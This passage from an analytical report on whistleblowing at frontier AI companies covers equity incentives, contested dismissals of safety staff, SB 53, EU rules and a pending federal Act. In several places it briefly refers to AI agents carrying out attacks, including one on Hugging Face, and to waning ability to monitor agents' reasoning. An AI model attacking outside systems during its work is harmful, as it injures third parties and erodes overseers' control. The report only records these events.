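AI staff also disagree about how large the dangers are. Of two well-informed engineers looking at the same model, one can put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent, and they can't tell from one safe launch who was right. An engineer who correctly says 1 percent will look wrong after 99 launches out of 100. A junior doctor who stops a surgeon from cutting in the wrong place can show everyone the mistake within minutes. Studies of hospitals may therefore underestimate how much the fear of looking foolish keeps AI staff quiet.

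A company would also struggle to tell whether a reform was working. Dey and colleagues could use courts and settlements as a rough measure of lawsuit quality to check that larger rewards had not attracted weaker lawsuits. An AI company that received twice as many warnings after a reform would have no comparable way to find out how many were well founded.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who described a chilling effect on publishing at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he had nearly $2 million in such shares, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

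The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel shares they had already earned. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and removed the promise from its standard exit paperwork.

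Kokotajlo acted even though he expected to lose a fortune, which supports the view that personal qualities matter. But many colleagues had left before him without forcing a change, and OpenAI was able to remove the financial penalty for everyone within days of the publicity. His courage and the rule change both contributed, but only the rule change helped people who were less brave.

The reform did nothing about unvested equity, the shares employees lose if they leave before a set date. Someone who resigns over a safety concern still loses these shares automatically, as she would at most technology companies, without anyone having to threaten her.

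### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 each. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimates that, at that price, the company's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth an average of about $44 million each, although early recruits held far more than recent ones.

Anthropic staff have yet to earn much of the gain on their share options. At the end of September, the options had gained $119 billion in value, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The remaining $46 billion is about $8.7 million per employee, excluding restricted stock units, another kind of share award.

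In the earlier worked example, the engineer could lose $1 million through retaliation and kept quiet. If she could lose $8.7 million, with the same 10 percent chance of retaliation, the expected cost of speaking up would rise from $105,000 to $875,000. She would speak up only if her sense of duty were worth more than $865,000 to her. This probably overstates the pressure, because someone who already has $20 million cares less about the next $8.7 million than someone with no savings does.

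The listing lets staff turn some of their shares into that kind of security. They could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's next results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days. An engineer who has sold a few million dollars' worth can afford a lawyer and several years without work, so dismissal should frighten her less than before the listing.

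An employee who owns shares in her company also has new reasons to keep quiet. A public warning could lower the share price, which would cost her and her colleagues money. Anthropic also gives extra shares when staff pledge theirs to charity. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three for each one. A $1 million pledge therefore becomes $4 million for charities. Even an employee who wants none of the money for herself may feel that a warning would hurt people she hopes to help.

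Few people seem to have left Anthropic before the listing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, thinks staff understood what they would give up by leaving. People also stay because they like the work or believe in it, so low turnover is weak evidence that equity is holding back anyone with a safety concern. A wave of resignations over safety as shares vest would be much stronger evidence.

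Staff of listed AI companies have one legal advantage, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Suppose a listed AI company tells investors that it monitors all its tests, and an engineer knows that a third of them have no records. The missing records may not break any safety law, but the statement to investors could break securities law, and reporting it to the SEC could earn her a reward. This is an awkward way to protect the public, because she would have to present a public danger as a deception of shareholders.

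### Two contested dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had told colleagues that she opposed an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and that she thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays both accounts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

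Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the adult mode. That makes her objection more credible, but it does not show why the company fired her.

The timing of a dismissal also does not establish whether it was retaliation. Suppose 300 people at a large company object to some product each year, and the company dismisses 4 percent of its staff annually for unrelated reasons. About one of the 300 would lose their job within a month of objecting by coincidence alone (300 × 0.04 ÷ 12). A long gap does not rule out retaliation, because a company that wanted to punish someone would have good reason to wait until it could cite something else.

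Colleagues have to draw conclusions from the same incomplete facts. If they suspect retaliation, they may keep quiet even when the company had a good reason for the dismissal. A company that did nothing wrong therefore benefits when an outsider whom staff trust investigates such cases.

A second dispute began in early October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but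 gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They describe their contacts with outsiders as part of their jobs and deny being the source of a press leak about new models that would be harder to monitor. They say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and that, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

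OpenAI may hold evidence that it has not published, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule in good faith. But if staff don't know what the rule forbids, they will probably avoid anything that might break it. The three write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In terms of the worked example, the dismissals raise other employees' estimate of the chance of retaliation, whatever the company intended.

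### Few employers and a lot of secrets

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more about safety when states raised unemployment benefits. Such a benefit would matter little to an AI engineer with millions of dollars in shares. She is more likely to fear losing the chance to work on frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them and a reputation as a troublemaker could reach them all.

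This fear may be exaggerated. Companies compete hard for experienced researchers, and some important safety work happens elsewhere. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at its rival Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. A senior researcher with such contacts can move more easily than a junior engineer on a work visa. The study's general finding may well hold at AI companies, but their staff would need something other than higher unemployment benefits.

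Secrecy makes an employee's decision harder in other ways. She can't show a log to a friend outside the company to check whether she is overreacting. If she goes public, a journalist may be unable to verify her claims without the documents she promised to keep confidential. In the October dismissals, outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers shared, so they can't judge whether sharing it was reckless.

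Staff at an AI company also rarely get news like OSHA's press releases, which seem to have encouraged workers to report dangers. If a colleague's warning leads to a fix, usually only her team hears about it, but everyone hears if she is fired. Staff may therefore overestimate the chance that they will be punished for a warning and underestimate the chance that it will lead to a fix.

### The law in December 2026

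California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law written for staff at frontier AI companies. The European Union has extended its existing whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. Congress is still considering a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

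| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Cover AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending |
| **Who it covers** | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and, by some accounts, contractors |
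| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal AI law, a security vulnerability, or a substantial and specific danger |
| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the company | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | The company or the government |
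| **Remedy** | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Depends on the country, but includes compensation | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| **Reward** | None | None | None |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger: a single incident must risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Beiermeister's reported concerns about sexual content and child safety would not clearly meet it, although other laws might protect some of them. An engineer worried that a model might repeat something like the attack on Hugging Face could not be sure that this concern would meet it either.

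SB 53 also protects staff who report a breach of the Act itself, and this protection may be more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her company had promised in its framework to monitor every test, the engineer with the missing monitoring records could report the gap without proving that anyone was in danger. The evaluator whose team leader dropped 200 requests might also be protected, if the published figure of 98 percent misled people about a catastrophic risk.

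But SB 53 covers only staff who deal with such risks as part of their job. An engineer on an unrelated product who came across the discarded results would probably have no protection under it, though De George thought such an engineer could have a duty to disclose them.

A covered employee who sues has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the disclosure. This makes dismissals easier to challenge, but it doesn't help much if the company has another well-documented reason for the dismissal.

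The EU rules cover more people, and the AI Act makes more dangerous conduct unlawful. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so can be a breach that staff may report. European law also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. However, it is unclear how far these rules would help someone who works in California for an American company.

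The federal Act would protect reports of a danger even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that American whistleblower law has used the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not required people to wait for a catastrophe. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and her employer could not enforce an agreement to settle such disputes in private arbitration. The Act would also override nondisclosure and severance agreements that stop staff from reporting AI risks, according to CDO Magazine's *Bipartisan Senators Introduce US AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

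How well a ban on retaliation protects staff depends on how much of their losses they can recover. Capitol Releases lists the Act's remedies as reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages. If a court awarded an engineer a year's salary of $500,000 but nothing for the $8.7 million in shares she had lost, she would recover about 5 percent of her losses. Whether the damages included those shares could matter more to her than the rest of the Act.

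None of the three offers rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that AI staff could still use the False Claims Act if their company defrauded the government. The SEC has also punished two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. Both routes are better suited to reporting deceptive marketing than to reporting a model that might be dangerous.

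Grassley tried in late September to pass the Act quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November. He and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends the protection to contractors, but according to Legal 500 the original Act already covered them.

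The amendment may never get a vote of its own. The Senate failed to bring its defence bill to the floor, and negotiators may work only from a committee's existing version, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The negotiators could still add the protections. Congress had not finished the bill by the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to attach separate provisions on AI chips. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

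Federal law could also weaken California's law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill published in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections but would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Whether the suspension would cover SB 53's protections for staff depends on the final wording.

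Even the proposed laws don't cover disclosures to many of the people AI staff might talk to. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explains that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a law that let any employee decide which outsiders could see them would be easy to abuse.

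### What companies have done themselves

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over non-disparagement agreements. In July 2025 campaigners found that five of six leading AI companies had not published their own policies. Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally and to update them monthly on what the company is doing in response.

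A published policy lets people compare companies' promises before they accept a job, but what happens to people who rely on those promises matters more. One employee told the campaigners that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences from using it, which a rule against dismissal would not prevent. A company would help more by publishing results, for example that staff filed 40 reports last year, that 12 changed a decision, and that 38 of the people who filed them still work there. The campaigners found no major AI company that published such results.

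No frontier AI company appears to have announced that it ties ordinary employees' pay or promotion to raising safety concerns. The closest example may be Microsoft, which said in 2024, after serious security breaches, that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. It later made security part of every employee's performance review. This shows that a large technology company can change what it rewards, but progress in cybersecurity is easier to measure than whether someone was right to question a launch.

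Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Korbak and colleagues say Altman committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI had earlier let in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but critics thought the investigators had too little time and access.

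Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but are employed by an outside organisation, could help with several of the problems in this section. They can see secret work, they have no unvested shares in the company, and the launch team does not decide their promotions. If they notice that a third of the monitoring records are missing, an engineer does not have to be the one to mention it. But their organisation still depends on the company for access, and they cannot stop a launch.

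The arrangement also fails if staff are afraid to talk to her. Whatever Korbak did or did not share, he says the company gave his contact with METR as the reason for dismissing him. Bullock's reading of the law suggests that a conversation with an evaluator might have no legal protection, even when the company invited the evaluator in. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would therefore be more useful than a general promise of openness. The researchers asked for one. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI's leaders told them they strongly agreed with the letter.

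### When managers face the same gap

An engineer can convince everyone above her that there is a safety problem and still not get it fixed. The chief executive may agree that the company should repeat its tests, but fear that a rival will launch first and take its customers. He then fails to act on a problem he recognises, just as an engineer does when she keeps quiet.

In an invented example, two companies are about to launch similar models, and each can delay its launch to repeat its tests. Repeating the tests would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion, so launching without repeating them has an expected cost of $200 million. If one company launches while its rival delays, it takes $1 billion of business from the rival. The table shows the results for the first company.

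| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | $0 | −$1,000 million |
| **Company launches** | +$800 million | −$200 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $800 million better off if it launches. The same is true of the rival, so both launch and each loses $200 million, although both would have been better off if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the two companies, which could be much larger.

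The Michigan hospitals let nurses stop a doctor without losing patients to a rival, and pilots reported mistakes without sending business to another airline. These reforms may therefore achieve less at a company that would lose a lot of money by acting on what it learns. Boeing is a closer comparison because it had both a rival and a delivery schedule.

Companies can delay a model despite competition. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic says it delayed training a model. In the example, a company would do better to delay, whatever its rival did, if the chance of an accident were above 5 percent, because the expected cost would then exceed the $1 billion at stake. Evidence from staff that raises an executive's estimate of that chance from 1 percent to 6 percent could therefore change his decision, which is one reason to make sure it reaches him. Liability for accidents or a rule that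 applied to every company would also reduce the advantage of launching first.

### Signing together

Staff can reduce the risk of speaking up by doing it together. If a company dismissed three signers of an open letter at random, each signer would have a 23 percent chance of losing their job if 13 people had signed, but less than a 1 percent chance if 394 had. A long list of names also shows worried staff that many colleagues share their view, which helps to reduce pluralistic ignorance.

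In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently did not think the group was large enough to protect them.

The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

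Some of the letter's requests have been met. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, so press coverage and people such as Kokotajlo deserve more of the credit. California now requires large developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels, and the federal Act would go further. The letter probably helped bring these ideas to lawmakers' attention, but others were campaigning for them too. The request for protection after public disclosure has made the least progress, at least in the United States.

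According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition named after the idea of controlling how fast companies develop more capable AI. This shows that many staff at one frontier company were willing to put their names to a safety concern, so not all AI staff stay silent.

It is harder to tell what the petition achieved. Altman promised access for outside evaluators that September, but he could have been persuaded by the petition, by Anthropic's similar promise the same month, or by the pressure OpenAI already faced over its agents' attacks. Signing a petition about the pace of a whole industry is also safer than telling the head of a launch that the date is too soon. Many of the 394 people who signed may never have objected to a particular decision.

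Petitions may still suit the problem of competition better than complaints inside one company. An executive who delays alone risks losing customers, but he risks much less if staff at rival companies are pressing for the same delay. For example, engineers at two companies could publicly ask both to accept the same limit on missing monitoring records. Each company would then find it harder to cite the other as a reason for ignoring the request.
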